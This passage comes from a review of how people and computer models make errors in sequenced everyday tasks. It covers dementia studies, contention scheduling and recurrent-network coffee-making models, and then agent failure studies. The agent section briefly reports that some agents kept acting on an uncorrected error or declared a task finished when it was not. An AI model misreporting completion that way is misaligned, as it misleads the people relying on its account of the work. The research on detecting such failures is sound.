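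The result for commission errors was the opposite of the prediction. People with a larger dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for working memory and executive control, made more commission errors. The correlation was a modest 0.27, rising to 0.34 after the adjustment for dementia. The researchers still said their findings supported the omission-commission account, because different regions predicted different errors. That pattern shows that the errors are separable, but it is poor evidence that weak executive control causes comm
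ission errors.

Giovannetti co-authored almost all of the studies behind the omission-commission account, including the one from Washington University. Some of the studies also share participants. A replication by an independent group, with patients matched on severity, would be more persuasive than another study of the same design.

### The goal-control model

In 2021 Giovannetti's group proposed the goal-control model, which combines the two sources of error in a single system. *Assessing everyday action in young adult athletes using the Virtual Kitchen Challenge* (Mis, Ando and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A person's goal of making breakfast activates subtasks such as making coffee, which activate smaller ones such as adding sugar. Objects can also activate actions directly, so the sight of a mug may start the coffee routine. Computer models of action, which the next section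 covers, use the same idea.

To succeed, the person then needs a strong representation of the goal and its subtasks. This representation relies on the temporal lobes, knowledge of the task and episodic memory, and it improves with practice. The person also needs executive control to activate each subtask at the right time, move on when it is finished and suppress whatever is irrelevant. In older adults, this control depends partly on the white matter that connects brain regions.

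A patient with a weak goal may stop before adding milk to the coffee because the intention has faded. If control is weak instead, the patient may still intend to add milk but be drawn to the sugar bowl and add a second spoonful. In the model, these faults can interact. A faded goal competes less strongly with a tempting object, so poor memory could lead to commission errors. Poor control could also lead to omissions, because a patient who becomes absorbed in a distractor may never return to the milk.

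This model would explain why distractors made people with vascular dementia miss steps and why severity predicted commission errors in the Parkinson's study, results that neither earlier account handles well. Brain damage often weakens both goals and control, which could be why so many groups of patients make similar errors. But if either fault can produce either kind of error, the model fits nearly any mix of errors unless researchers specify in advance where or when each fault should appear.

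In *Understanding the Impact of Mild Episodic Memory Difficulties on Everyday Tasks*, Tassoni, Cutrone and colleagues (2025) predicted that if goals fade too early in people with poor memory, their errors should increase towards the end of a task. They filmed 39 healthy older adults and 15 with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia preparing a breakfast and a lunch. Coders who did not know the hypothesis or anyone's diagnosis sorted the errors into the beginning, middle and end of the task. The impaired group made significantly more errors than the healthy group only at the end. Across all participants, errors at the end correlated with two memory tests (−0.33 and −0.37) and had essentially no correlation with two executive tests.

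This is good evidence that timing matters, though the group of 15 was small and the difference in the middle of the task came close to significance. The result also weakens the case for linking memory specifically to omissions. People with mild memory problems generally complete the steps, so Tassoni and colleagues counted errors of all kinds, and the total still correlated with memory. Mckniff, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Inefficiencies in Everyday Tasks are Significantly More Frequent*, likewise found that people with mild cognitive impairment made more needless reaches, touches and movements, and that these were associated with poorer episodic memory, even though they look more like lapses of control than forgotten steps.

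If practice strengthens goals, memory should matter most the first time someone does a task, and executive control should matter most once the task is familiar. Mis and colleagues asked 81 college athletes to prepare a virtual breakfast and lunch on a touchscreen, first with feedback and then without. As predicted, athletes with better memories needed fewer touches in the first round but not in the second. Athletes who did better on a test of ignoring distracting symbols acted more efficiently in the second round, but also in the first.

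Only half of the prediction held. The athletes' scores also measured time and touches, not kinds of error. Five cognitive tests, three scores and two rounds gave 30 possible correlations. Four were statistically significant, where one or two would be expected by chance.

### Noticing and correcting errors

The final record of a task also depends on what a person does after making an error. *Error detection and correction patterns in dementia* (Bettcher, Giovannetti and colleagues, 2008) studied this in 53 people, 29 with Alzheimer's disease, 20 with vascular dementia and 4 with both. Two raters watched videos of the NAT and counted an error as detected if the patient remarked on it, tried to fix it or fixed it. They also included microslips, which by definition count as both detected and corrected.

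On average, patients detected 32.7% of their errors and corrected 75.8% of those they detected, or about a quarter of all their errors. They made almost six times as many errors as six healthy controls but a similar number of microslips. They more often corrected an error by stopping partway through it than by returning to it after doing something else. Their fast, automatic checks seem to have been less impaired than their ability to notice a completed error.

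These rates could be too low, because patients may notice an error without showing it. The scoring rules also make detected omissions rare. If a patient notices a missing step and carries it out, the step no longer counts as an omission, so an omission can count as detected only if the patient mentions it but does not repair it. Bettcher and colleagues did not compare detection across kinds of error, so their study does not show how much this matters.

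Patients with more severe dementia or poorer memory were no worse at detecting their errors, and detection did not differ between Alzheimer's and vascular dementia. The best predictor was a common test of executive control, in which patients produce words that begin with a given letter, but it explained only 9% of the variation. Correction was related to a different executive test, drawing a clock, which explained 11%. These results make it hard to treat poor error detection as just another effect of a general shortage of cognitive resources. A count of errors alone also gives little idea of how many the patient will notice.

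In the Washington University study, about 70% of the commission errors were order errors, and people with a larger prefrontal cortex made more of these. Better monitoring may explain this puzzling result. Suppose two people pack biscuits without wrapping them in foil. One never notices, and the scorer records an omission. The other notices, takes the biscuits out and wraps them, and the scorer records an order error, which is a commission. The same initial error is therefore scored as a commission for the person with better monitoring. The researchers offered this explanation only after seeing the results, but they could test it by scoring the initial error and the repair separately.

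### What one patient's errors can show

Even the clearest group differences leave a lot of overlap between individuals. In the Washington University study, omissions averaged 35% of errors in very mild Alzheimer's and 57% in mild Alzheimer's, but the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points within each group. If the shares were roughly normally distributed, a random person with mild Alzheimer's would have a larger share of omissions than a random person with very mild Alzheimer's only about 70% of the time. This difference is also one of severity, and the evidence linking error types to severity is better than the evidence linking them to any specific cause.

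A clinician who sees many omissions therefore has some reason to suspect a more severe impairment and to test the patient's memory. If a patient is clearly impaired but attempts nearly every step and makes mostly commission errors, the clinician has reason to examine executive control more closely. Neither pattern can establish a diagnosis. A single task is especially weak evidence, since the stroke patients who failed at making tea did not reliably fail at filing.

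The evidence is thinner for finer categories of error, such as perseveration and object substitution. Most of these studies compare omissions with all commission errors combined, and in schizophrenia only some of the commission errors separated from omissions. None of the studies links perseveration or object substitution to a fault of its own. A patient known as HG shows why it is risky to guess the cause from the kind of error. HG was severely impaired at everyday tasks such as making tea and brushing teeth, and sometimes used the wrong objects. Yet HG could name and define all of the objects and show how to use them, so a loss of knowledge about the objects is unlikely to explain these errors.

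The researchers who studied HG looked for the cause of the errors by changing the task. They added or removed related distractors, supplied written instructions, gave one command at a time, demonstrated the task first, and split it into smaller goals. Each change supplies something the patient might lack or removes something that might interfere. For example, if the patient stops omitting steps when given one command at a time, they may have been losing track of the sequence. But almost any help also makes a task less demanding, so an overall improvement would also fit the resource account. A change is more informative if it reduces one kind of error and leaves the others as they were.

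## What models explain how these errors arise?

Much of the theory of sequencing errors rests on two computer programs that simulate making a cup of coffee. The first uses a hierarchy of action plans, written by its programmers, that compete for control of the hands. The second is a small neural network that learns from examples and has no separate plan for any task. Both make humanlike errors when their designers disrupt them, but the first seems to need different faults to produce different errors, whereas a single fault produces nearly all of them in the second.

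### Contention scheduling

In 1980, Norman and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed that people select routine actions through a competition among schemas, which they called contention scheduling. Schemas are stored plans for familiar behaviour, such as spreading butter or making instant coffee. A separate supervisory system deals with new or difficult situations, but only by strengthening or weakening schemas. Cooper and colleagues compare the two systems to a horse and its rider. The horse walks, avoids the trees and can find its own way home, while the rider pulls on the reins at a fork.

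For almost two decades the theory existed only in words, so nobody could check whether such a competition would produce a cup of coffee. *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000) implemented it as a working program. The program simulates making coffee from a hospital breakfast tray with 13 objects, including a coffee packet, a sugar bowl, a milk carton and irrelevant items such as salt and orange juice. Cooper and Shallice chose this task because Schwartz's team had filmed HH, the patient who put butter into coffee, making coffee from such a tray.

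Each schema in the program achieves a goal, and its parts are smaller goals, not fixed movements. Making coffee, for example, requires getting coffee, sugar and milk into the mug. One schema adds sugar from a bowl with a spoon, and another adds it by tearing open a packet. The spoon schema has four smaller goals: hold a suitable implement, get sugar onto it, empty it into the mug and put it down. The lowest level of the hierarchy consists of 12 basic actions, such as picking up and pouring.

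Every schema has an activation, a number between 0 and 1 that changes on each cycle of the program. At rest it is 0.10. When it passes a threshold of 0.60, the program selects the schema, which can then pass activation to the schemas below it. If the threshold is much lower, the program selects schemas before the competition between them is resolved. If the threshold is above 0.95, the program never selects most schemas.

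Suppose the program has selected the schema for making coffee, and the coffee powder is already in the mug. Activation flows down to the schemas for adding sugar and milk. Objects on the tray also activate any schema that could use them. Schemas that serve the same goal, or share a smaller goal, suppress each other in proportion to their own activation, so small differences in activation grow. Random noise breaks ties, which is why the program sometimes adds milk before sugar.

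If the spoon-and-bowl schema wins, it activates its parts. While the hand is empty, the tray supports picking something up but not dipping, emptying or putting down. Once the spoon is in the hand, the tray supports dipping. Another rule prevents the program from putting down the spoon until the sugar is in the mug. In one typical run, the program selected the sugar schema on cycle 198, picked up the spoon on cycle 222, dipped it on 242, emptied it on 249 and put it down on 268.

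The program also has to choose the right objects for each action. Each object has a separate activation for each of three roles: implement, source and target. While the program adds sugar, the spoon is highly active as an implement, the bowl as a source and the mug as a target. For each role, the program uses the most active object that physically fits the action. It can therefore select the correct action but use the wrong object, which is an object substitution.

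As the program achieves each goal, it ticks that goal off the higher-level schema's list. When a schema's list is complete, the schema starts to suppress itself, and a competing schema, such as adding milk, can take over.

### How activation changes

The rule that updates each schema on each cycle is:

A(t + 1) = f(P × f⁻¹(A(t)) + N(t))

A(t) is the schema's activation on cycle t, and N(t) is the net input it receives on that cycle. The function f is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with f(0) equal to the resting level of 0.10. Its inverse, f⁻¹, converts the current activation back into the accumulated input that produced it. P is persistence, which Cooper and Shallice set at 0.80.

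On each cycle, the program keeps 80% of the accumulated input, adds the new input and converts the total back into an activation. An input from three cycles ago counts for about half its original value (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A steady input builds up to five times its single-cycle value, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. When the input stops, the activation falls back to 0.10.

The net input combines four influences and a little noise:

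N = c[sS + (1 − s)L] + (1 − c)[dT + (1 − d)E] + noise

- S is the schema's support for itself. It equals the schema's own activation until all its goals are complete, and then turns negative.
- L is suppression by rivals. Each rival contributes minus the amount by which its activation exceeds 0.10.
- T is top-down support. It equals the activation of the selected schema above, divided by that schema's number of goals. It is zero if the goal is already complete or an earlier step must come first.
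- E is the influence of the environment, meaning the objects on the tray and the free hands.

For example, a selected schema with three goals and an activation of 0.9 gives 0.3 to each schema that is ready to run. The weights c, s and d lie between 0 and 1 and set each influence's share, so raising one influence lowers another. The same change that increases schemas' support for themselves reduces the suppression they receive from rivals.

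### Which damage produces which error

Cooper and Shallice treat stress, fatigue, distraction and brain damage as changes in these settings. People who kept diaries of their slips for Reason gave a median distraction rating of 6 out of 7, which suggests that the supervisory system was handling other tasks. The table lists settings that produced each kind of error, with an example from the program's runs.

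| Error | Change in the settings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capture error | Schemas support themselves too strongly, or the environment has too much influence | Drinking from the sugar bowl before making the coffee |
| Omission | Top-down support and the environment have too little influence, or schemas support themselves too weakly | Opening the milk carton and putting it down without pouring |
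| Perseveration | Schemas support themselves too strongly, so they stay selected too long | Adding sugar from the bowl, then from a packet, then pouring the same packet again |
| Object substitution | Schemas activate their objects too weakly, or noise is high | Pouring from the cereal bowl into the coffee |

A clinician can't reliably use this table to infer the fault from the error, because excessive self-support appears in two rows and an omission has at least two possible causes. The program can also omit a step after selecting the right schema, if it can't find a suitable object or a free hand for the action.

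The main experiment raised more doubts. Schwartz's team had attributed HH's errors to weak top-down control, which corresponds to a low value of d. Cooper and Shallice varied d from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and ran the coffee task 50 times at each value. The program avoided errors only when d was between about 0.75 and 0.95. Below 0.65, most of its actions were needless repetitions, and it also omitted steps. Below 0.35, it mostly picked up objects and put them down again, as some patients with frontal damage do.

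Changing one setting produced several kinds of error. The program's behaviour looked normal whenever d was above 0.57 under the coding system that Schwartz's team had used for HH, but a variant of their later, more detailed system revealed errors in the same runs up to a d of about 0.75.

Between 0.65 and 0.75, the program typically appeared to leave out one subtask and repeat another, but its internal activations showed a single object substitution. For example, it set out to add milk but picked up the sugar packet, then performed every milk step with it. A scorer watching the actions would record missing milk and several repeated sugar steps. Cooper and Shallice concede that nobody could tell the two explanations apart without looking inside the program, and call this a general problem for studies of such behaviour.

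The program only partly reproduced HH's behavior. With d around 0.60 to 0.62, it resembled HH in how many of its actions contributed nothing to the next goal and in how much it varied between attempts. But HH put oatmeal into the coffee mug nine times during 28 filmed breakfasts, while the scorers found no object substitutions in the program's runs. Cooper and Shallice suggest that eating a whole breakfast kept other foods active in HH's mind, or that HH had a second fault in the link between schemas and objects. Either could be true, but the theory is hard to refute if it can add a second fault whenever the first doesn't fit.

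Perseveration also needs more than one explanation. HG, the patient who used the wrong objects despite knowing what they were for, tended to repeat a single action, such as cutting tape for a parcel. Another patient, FK, tended to go back to something already finished, such as adding milk to tea. Varying d produced only HG's kind. Once the program ticks off a goal, the goal stays ticked until the larger task ends, so the program never returns to a finished subtask. Cooper and Shallice propose that FK's kind would appear if the ticking-off were subject to error or decay. The person who sweetens the coffee again after adding milk shows FK's kind, although both kinds are clinically labelled perseveration.

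### A network without stored plans

Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), objected that the programmers of hierarchical models had built in much of what needed explaining, including the hierarchy, the order of the steps and the list of finished goals. They asked how a person could learn such a hierarchy. To store "adding sugar" as a unit, a learner has to know where it begins and ends, but people seem to find those boundaries partly by already knowing the sequence.

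They also pointed out that routines change with their context. For example, a waiter may serve three regular customers who take different amounts of sugar: none, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single schema for adding sugar cannot fit all three, while separate schemas don't capture what the versions have in common.

Their alternative is a recurrent network, a neural network that feeds part of its own previous state back into itself. Its input describes two things, the object it is looking at and the object it is holding. Its output is one of 19 actions. Some of these, such as pouring, change the simulated kitchen, and others only move the network's gaze to another object. Between the input and the output lies a hidden layer of 50 units, which updates at each step as follows:

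h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t − 1))

Here x(t) is the network's current perceptual input, h(t − 1) is the hidden layer's pattern one step earlier, and W and U are tables of connection strengths. The function σ maps each total to a value between 0 and 1. Everything the network retains about its past is therefore held in 50 numbers, which it recalculates at every step.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of making coffee and two of making tea. The coffee versions differed in whether sugar came before or after cream, and whether it came from a packet or a bowl. One version takes 37 steps, counting movements of the gaze. At each step the network produced an action, and the training procedure adjusted the connections to bring that action closer to the correct one. Training went through the examples 20,000 times. Botvinick and Plaut also trained it on 267 single-step examples of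 which actions are possible with the objects. For example, something can be put down only while it is being held.

When there was an instruction to make coffee or tea, it appeared only on the first step. The trained network completed 300 test runs without an error, using no schema for adding sugar and no list of finished goals.

When the network adds sugar from a packet, it passes through almost the same series of hidden patterns for tea as for coffee, because the actions are identical. But the two series are slightly offset, and the offset carries the information about which drink is being made. A similar offset distinguishes coffee with sugar from coffee without. After retraining on the waiter's three orders, the network made all of them correctly and used very similar patterns for the steps they shared.

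### Why errors appear between subtasks

Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden layer after every step, which can easily corrupt small offsets. They used a little noise to represent distraction and a lot to represent brain damage.

With a little noise added, the network made most of its errors where one subtask ended and another began. The subtasks usually stayed intact but occurred in the wrong place. For example, the network skipped the sugar and went straight to the cream, added sugar again after the cream, or put cream into tea. People make similar slips. In one that Reason collected, someone walking through the back porch to the car stopped to put on boots and a gardening jacket.

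Boundaries between subtasks are vulnerable because similar situations call for different actions there. When the network has just stirred in the cream, the cup looks the same whether or not it contains sugar. The next step is to drink if it does and to fetch the sugar if it doesn't, and only a slight difference in the hidden pattern distinguishes the two cases. In the middle of adding cream, with an open carton over the cup, the right action is to pour in either case, so a corrupted pattern does no visible harm.

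The corruption can therefore begin well before the error. Botvinick and Plaut examined ten runs in which the network added sugar twice. At each step of adding the cream, they measured how far the hidden pattern was from the normal patterns for sugared and unsugared coffee. On average, it became closer to the unsugared pattern several steps before the network reached for the sugar again. The network performed those intervening steps correctly, so the fault became visible in the record only at the first error.

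The normal patterns for sugared and unsugared coffee are most alike in the middle of adding cream, so that is where noise can most easily turn one into the other. This led to the prediction that an interruption in the middle of a subtask should cause more errors at the next boundary than an interruption just before that boundary. In the simulation, a single burst of noise midway through adding the cream led to many errors, while an equal burst at the end led to none.

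Botvinick and Bylsma then asked healthy people to make coffee repeatedly, with occasional interruptions. As predicted, participants made more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask. This is better evidence for the network than a match to errors psychologists had already catalogued, because common sense might suggest that a distraction is most disruptive right before a decision. But it doesn't rule out other explanations. Someone interrupted mid-subtask also has to resume an unfinished job, and the effort of finding their place could displace their memory of earlier steps. Cooper and colleagues mention another model, by Trafton and others, in which the memory codes that guide action decay over time and the context can revive them. A model of that kind might also explain the result.

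### How practice produces capture errors

The network's most common error in making tea was to add cream, which was used only in coffee during training. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network on different mixtures of the two tasks, then instructed it to make tea, applying the same amount of noise each time.

| Training mixture | Odds of adding cream to tea |
|---|---|
| Five times as much tea as coffee | 0.02 |
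| Equal amounts | 0.07 |
| Five times as much coffee as tea | 0.15 |

As noise moves the hidden pattern from the one for tea towards the one for coffee, the network's choice switches at some point from putting down the spoon to reaching for the cream. More practice at coffee moves that point closer to the normal tea pattern, so less noise is needed to cause the error. This reproduces people's tendency to slip from a rarer task into a more common one, as Norman's driver did on the way to the fish store. In Cooper and Shallice's program, by contrast, the programmers fixed the connections in advance, and practice has no effect.

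With heavy noise, the network's behaviour became fragmented and omissions made up a growing share of its errors, as they do in more severely impaired patients. This happens partly because an interrupted sequence rarely reaches its goal, and partly because of the network's training. Looking at objects, picking them up and putting them down were possible in many training situations, while tearing and pouring were possible in only a few. When the hidden pattern no longer resembles any familiar situation, the network defaults to the general-purpose actions and omits those that complete a subtask.

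The proportions of error types fit the patient data less well than the trend does. At a moderately high level of noise, 77% of the network's errors were omissions, compared with the 30% to 40% that Botvinick and Plaut cite for patients. Order errors and perseverations together made up 15%, and all other kinds made up 8%. Botvinick and Plaut used a simplified version of the clinical coding scheme, which may account for some of the difference.

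In this network, one kind of damage can produce every major kind of error. Noise can lead to an omission, a perseveration or a capture error, depending on where it falls and which familiar pattern is nearby. This agrees with the resource account, and it makes it unlikely that we could infer a specific fault from a single error. The network can repeat both single actions and whole subtasks, but uniform noise doesn't readily explain why, of the patients HG and FK, one mostly repeats single actions and the other mostly repeats whole subtasks.

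### The dispute over stored hierarchies

Cooper and Shallice published a critique of the network in 2006. According to Cooper and colleagues, one of its main targets was the waiter simulation, in which the network needed fresh training to learn the three orders. People can immediately follow an instruction to add a second spoonful of sugar to coffee, but the network could not do so after learning to add one. Cooper and Shallice argued that people run their usual coffee routine and rely on the supervisory system to repeat the part that adds sugar. They also objected that the network doesn't represent what its actions are for, so it can't recombine familiar parts to reach a new goal.

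Botvinick and Plaut replied in the same year. According to Cooper and colleagues, they argued that more varied training would make such a network more flexible. Cooper and colleagues also quote them as conceding "the distinction between two interacting systems underlying action control", one for habits and one for goals. Botvinick and Plaut intended their network to model only the habit system.

That concession removed much of the conflict, since both sides now accepted that something outside the habit system can redirect it. They still disagreed about whether the habit system contains separate plans for its subtasks. Errors are poor evidence on that point because an intact subtask in the wrong place seems to come from a stored plan, yet the network produces the same error without one.

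### The Goal Circuit Model

Cooper and colleagues built their Goal Circuit Model as a compromise. They kept the recurrent network and added 18 units that represent goals: two for the drinks, five for subtasks such as adding sugar, and 11 for small goals such as getting the spoon. At each step, the network produces an action and predicts the next goals. The predicted goals can serve as input on the following step, or a simulated supervisory system can supply the goals instead.

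This network also practised each goal separately, whereas the original had learned whole sequences. A simulated kitchen determined the correct next action from the current state of the objects. In half of the training, the researchers switched off the goal input after the first step so that the network would learn to work with and without it.

After 5,000 rounds of training, the network made tea or coffee correctly in about 50% of attempts without further guidance, but in over 95% when the supervisory system supplied the right goals at every step. After 40,000 rounds, it succeeded in 95% of attempts without guidance. With practice, the network came to rely on habit instead of the goals, as people seem to do.

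Cooper and colleagues then tested the network on drinks it had never made, with the supervisory system supplying the goals. The network made coffee without sugar and coffee without cream almost flawlessly. For tea without sugar and tea with cream, it succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts at best. Its success rate for drinks with two sugars never reliably exceeded 40%.

The difference between coffee and tea came from the training. The network had learned to add sugar and cream to coffee in either order, so several next steps were familiar at each point. In tea, sugar always led straight to drinking, and the supervisory system often failed to override a transition with no alternatives. But learning two orders for coffee also led to omissions in ordinary coffee making. Even without added noise or damage, the network sometimes confused the two orders and left out the sugar or the cream.

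Another reason the network failed to add a second sugar was that its routine took the lid off the sugar bowl and never put it back, so the next time it used the bowl, it tried to remove a lid that was already off. Cooper and colleagues retrained it from 1,024 starting states, in which objects were open or closed at random and different things were already in view or in the hand. Success at making coffee with two sugars rose from about 25% to about 75%.

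The model partly answers the objection that the original network could not follow new instructions. It explains less about why particular errors occur, because the researchers scored each attempt mainly as a success or a failure. They also chose the 18 goals themselves, so Botvinick and Plaut's question about how a learner discovers the parts of a task still applies, though less strongly.

### What carries over to a transformer

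Most current language models use a transformer, a kind of neural network that works differently from all three models of coffee making. The points below are inferred from the designs, not from findings about agents.

A recurrent network compresses its past into one small pattern and overwrites that pattern at every step. A transformer can access all the earlier text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, each time it produces another word. If an early line of an agent's record shows that a customer has paid, that line is still there, unchanged, a hundred steps later. The gradual drift in Botvinick and Plaut's network could not corrupt it, so any "forgetting" that leads an agent to repeat a completed step needs a different explanation.

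The line may no longer be there, because a long run may outgrow the context window and the software around the model may then cut the record or replace it with a summary. The summary would act like the hidden layer, because it is small, changes as the run goes on, and can lose the one detail that matters later. Alternatively, the line may be present but have too little influence on the next action, perhaps because much similar text surrounds it. Or the record may never have contained the outcome, as with a charge that timed out.

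These explanations can be tested in different ways. If a summary dropped the line recording an action's outcome, restoring the full record should help. If the line was there but had little influence, repeating it just before the next action should help, even though this adds no information. If the outcome was never recorded, neither change will help.

The effect of practice is more likely to carry over. Transformers also learn from examples, so they may follow a common sequence instead of a rarer one that begins with the same steps. An agent that has seen many jobs end with an email to the customer might send one when the user asked only for a draft. The Goal Circuit Model's difficulty with the tea task suggests that an instruction may fail to override a transition that had no alternatives in training. But the instruction stays in a transformer's context throughout the run, whereas Botvinick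 and Plaut's network received it only on the first step, so errors at subtask boundaries could be rarer.

Botvinick and Plaut added noise directly to the hidden layer of their recurrent network. In a language model, noise often comes from choosing each word partly at random, and the chosen word then becomes part of the text that shapes everything after it. The recurrent network tended to fall back into a familiar routine after an error, but a false sentence in an agent's record, such as a note that an unpaid invoice has been paid, stays there until something corrects or removes it. That sentence could cause a long series of consistent errors, though an investigator could find it.

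For language model agents, contention scheduling is mainly useful as a vocabulary for describing errors. It helps to ask whether an agent's action was influenced more by the user's goal or by a cue in its surroundings, such as a button on a web page. But a transformer has no known counterpart to the weights s and d, so a repeated payment isn't evidence that one of them is too high.

To adapt the interruption experiment to agents, researchers could insert an unrelated request in the middle of a subtask in some runs and between subtasks in others, testing each case with the full record and with a summary. If mid-subtask interruptions caused more errors only when the agent relied on a summary, the likely cause would be information lost in the summary. If they also caused more errors with the full record, the agent would be failing to use information it still had.

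## What do studies of agents' runs show about how long tasks fail?

Researchers who study agents' failures usually read finished runs, mark the wrong steps and sort them into their own categories rather than the clinical ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, did this for 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a command-line terminal or analysed biological data. They found that most steps are correct, but the step after a wrong one is often wrong too, and most runs that go wrong never recover.

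### Labelling the errors

The sample contains 1,851 terminal runs, 565 software runs and 102 science runs. Terminal and software runs typically take about 30 steps and science runs about 10, but the longest run has 200. The terminal and software runs come from existing collections and used models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, that are no longer the newest. Current agents may make fewer errors or a different mix of errors.

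A step counts as an error only if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes something, not just a look at a file; it must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time; and it must lead away from any route that could still complete the task. The second condition sensibly excludes bad luck, as with the delayed payments in Li's experiments. The annotators must have applied the third more loosely than it is worded, because agents completed 343 of the tasks despite an error.

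Two people independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. The team also checked the original collections' step-by-step labels for the software and terminal runs. It labelled only the first error in each science run, so all 6,967 errors in the full count come from software and terminal runs.

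Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, then assigned each error one of 88 kinds, grouped into 10 families. Rahman and colleagues had drafted this codebook from earlier papers and a first reading of failed runs. Ten of the kinds never turned up. The model was given the steps that people had marked as wrong, so it didn't have to find the errors. When Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated the work, the two models' agreement (kappa) was 0.66 on the family but only 0.30 on the exact kind, so the researchers draw no conclusions from single kinds. Even the families deserve some caution, because both models are from Google and may classify errors in similar ways, and people might sort them differently.

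Scoring the NAT is easier because its error lists cover particular tasks, whereas this codebook has to fit any task an agent might attempt.

### Root errors and knock-on errors

If an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed and issues three commands that need it, the terminal will reject all three. The assumption is a root error, and the rejected commands are knock-on errors that follow from it. Counting all four errors equally would make invalid commands look like the main problem.

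The judge also decided which errors were root errors, and the two models agreed on these decisions with a kappa of 0.64. The last column of the table below is derived from the other two.

| Family | Share of all errors | Share of the family that are root errors | Share of all root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid or repeated command | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning, such as a strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
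| Reasoning, such as misdiagnosing a bug | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment, such as assuming a missing program is there | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Six other families | 13.2% | 45% | 13% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures start with errors of reasoning and planning, and that action errors are mostly symptoms. Their figures for first errors support this. Reasoning and planning account for 46% of first errors but 35% of all errors, while action accounts for 24% of first errors and 45% of all errors. But action errors are so common that they still form the largest group of root errors, meaning those not caused by an earlier error. Treating every action error as a symptom would miss about a third of root errors.

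The figures also imply about 3,150 root errors across the roughly 1,090 software and terminal runs that contained any error, or about three per run, which fits poorly with the idea that a single early error decides the run. Root errors fall from 58% of errors in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so agents are still making new errors near the end. An agent whose first error was corrected might well have made another.

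Calling an error a knock-on error means claiming that an earlier error caused it, and a judge who only reads the record has to guess whether it would have happened anyway. A more direct test would restore the environment to the moment before the first error, correct that step and let the agent continue, repeating this several times. Later errors that usually disappeared would be knock-on errors.

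### What happens after the first error

Of the 1,122 runs with a first error, 69.5% failed the task. In 38.5%, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the error. In 72.6%, the agent kept acting without correcting it, or declared the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of the runs. In most runs, the agent acknowledged the error at some point, usually because the environment had returned an error message. When there was no visible sign of a problem, agents caught the error in only about one run in seven.

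Noticing the first error seems to have made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. Agents repairing software missed their first error in 76% of cases but still completed the task 72% of the time. The researchers attribute this to failing tests and error messages, which led the agents to a fix even when their own reasoning had missed the problem. Agents working in the terminal usually noticed the error but completed only 19% of the tasks. Within each domain, agents that noticed the error were at most two percentage points more likely to recover than those that didn't.

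By comparison, the people with dementia in Bettcher and colleagues' 2008 study corrected about three-quarters of the errors they detected. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a patient gets credit for repairing one error, but a run counts as recovered only if the agent completes the whole task. An agent can repair one error and then fail because of another. An agent could also notice an error without leaving any sign of it in OpenHands, one of the programs that connected the software agents to their tools, because OpenHands doesn't expose the model's reasoning. Rahman and colleagues describe their results on noticing and recovery as only directional.

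The evidence for clustering is firmer, because it depends only on the human-checked labels. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% in the terminal. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. If these chances stayed constant, a streak of wrong steps would last on average about 1.7 steps in software (1/(1 − 0.404)) and 2.4 in the terminal.

Errors cluster in certain runs, so it is misleading to treat every step as an independent risk. About 10.9% of all terminal steps were wrong, but 55% of the terminal runs contained no errors. If errors were independent, a run of 31 steps, the average length, would have about a 3% chance of containing none (0.891³¹ ≈ 0.03).

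But clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. A hard task could itself cause many errors close together. An agent that follows a bad strategy for ten steps may also get ten error labels for a single decision.

In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators could not identify a decisive first error, so the analysis of first errors leaves these runs out. Rahman and colleagues say that these failures build up gradually. Omissions might explain some of them, because a step missing from the middle of a run gives an annotator no moment to mark, unlike a false declaration that the task is finished. Every step the agent did take may look fine. In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

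### Finding the first error automatically

People cannot read every run, so developers would like a model to do it. Rahman and colleagues gave six models a benchmark of 1,423 of the runs, called TRAVERSE, and asked for the first wrong step in each. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of the flawed software runs and 32.3% of the flawed terminal runs. The worst score on software was 7.2%. The best score on science was 63.2%, but those runs are much shorter and only 38 of them contained errors. Models often came close, and accepting an answer within three steps of the right one raised GPT-5.5's score on software from 21.9% to 48.7%. A much smaller model that the team trained on labels like the benchmark's did better than all six, and newer general models might too.

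Deciding whether a run contained any error was easier, but GPT-5.5 flagged too many runs and Claude Opus 4.6 too few. On software, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed runs, but about two in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the flawed runs.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, found that it is similarly difficult to locate the first error made by agents that search the web to answer hard questions. They ran three models on 465 questions with two agent frameworks, which gave 2,790 runs. They divided each run into spans similar to subtasks, each with one local objective, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed errors, and human experts accepted, changed or rejected them. On a benchmark of 1,000 of these runs, with about 12 spans each, models that only read the run found the first faulty span 10%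 to 16% of the time. The researchers' own method, which tracks each claim the agent makes and the evidence for it, raised the best score to 24%.

One of their examples shows why judges miss the first error. The agent has to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. It settles on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking that the match fits, and later applies a clue about when the losing player turned professional to the winner. Most of the simpler judging methods flagged only this confusion and missed the hasty choice that led to it. In Botvinick and Plaut's network, a fault could grow for several steps before it showed in the actions, but this agent's earlier error was already in the record of its run.

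Wang, Feng and colleagues also found at least one faulty span in 97.3% of failed runs and in 36.9% of successful ones. An error during a run therefore doesn't reliably show that the run failed, and a correct answer is only weak evidence that the agent worked properly.

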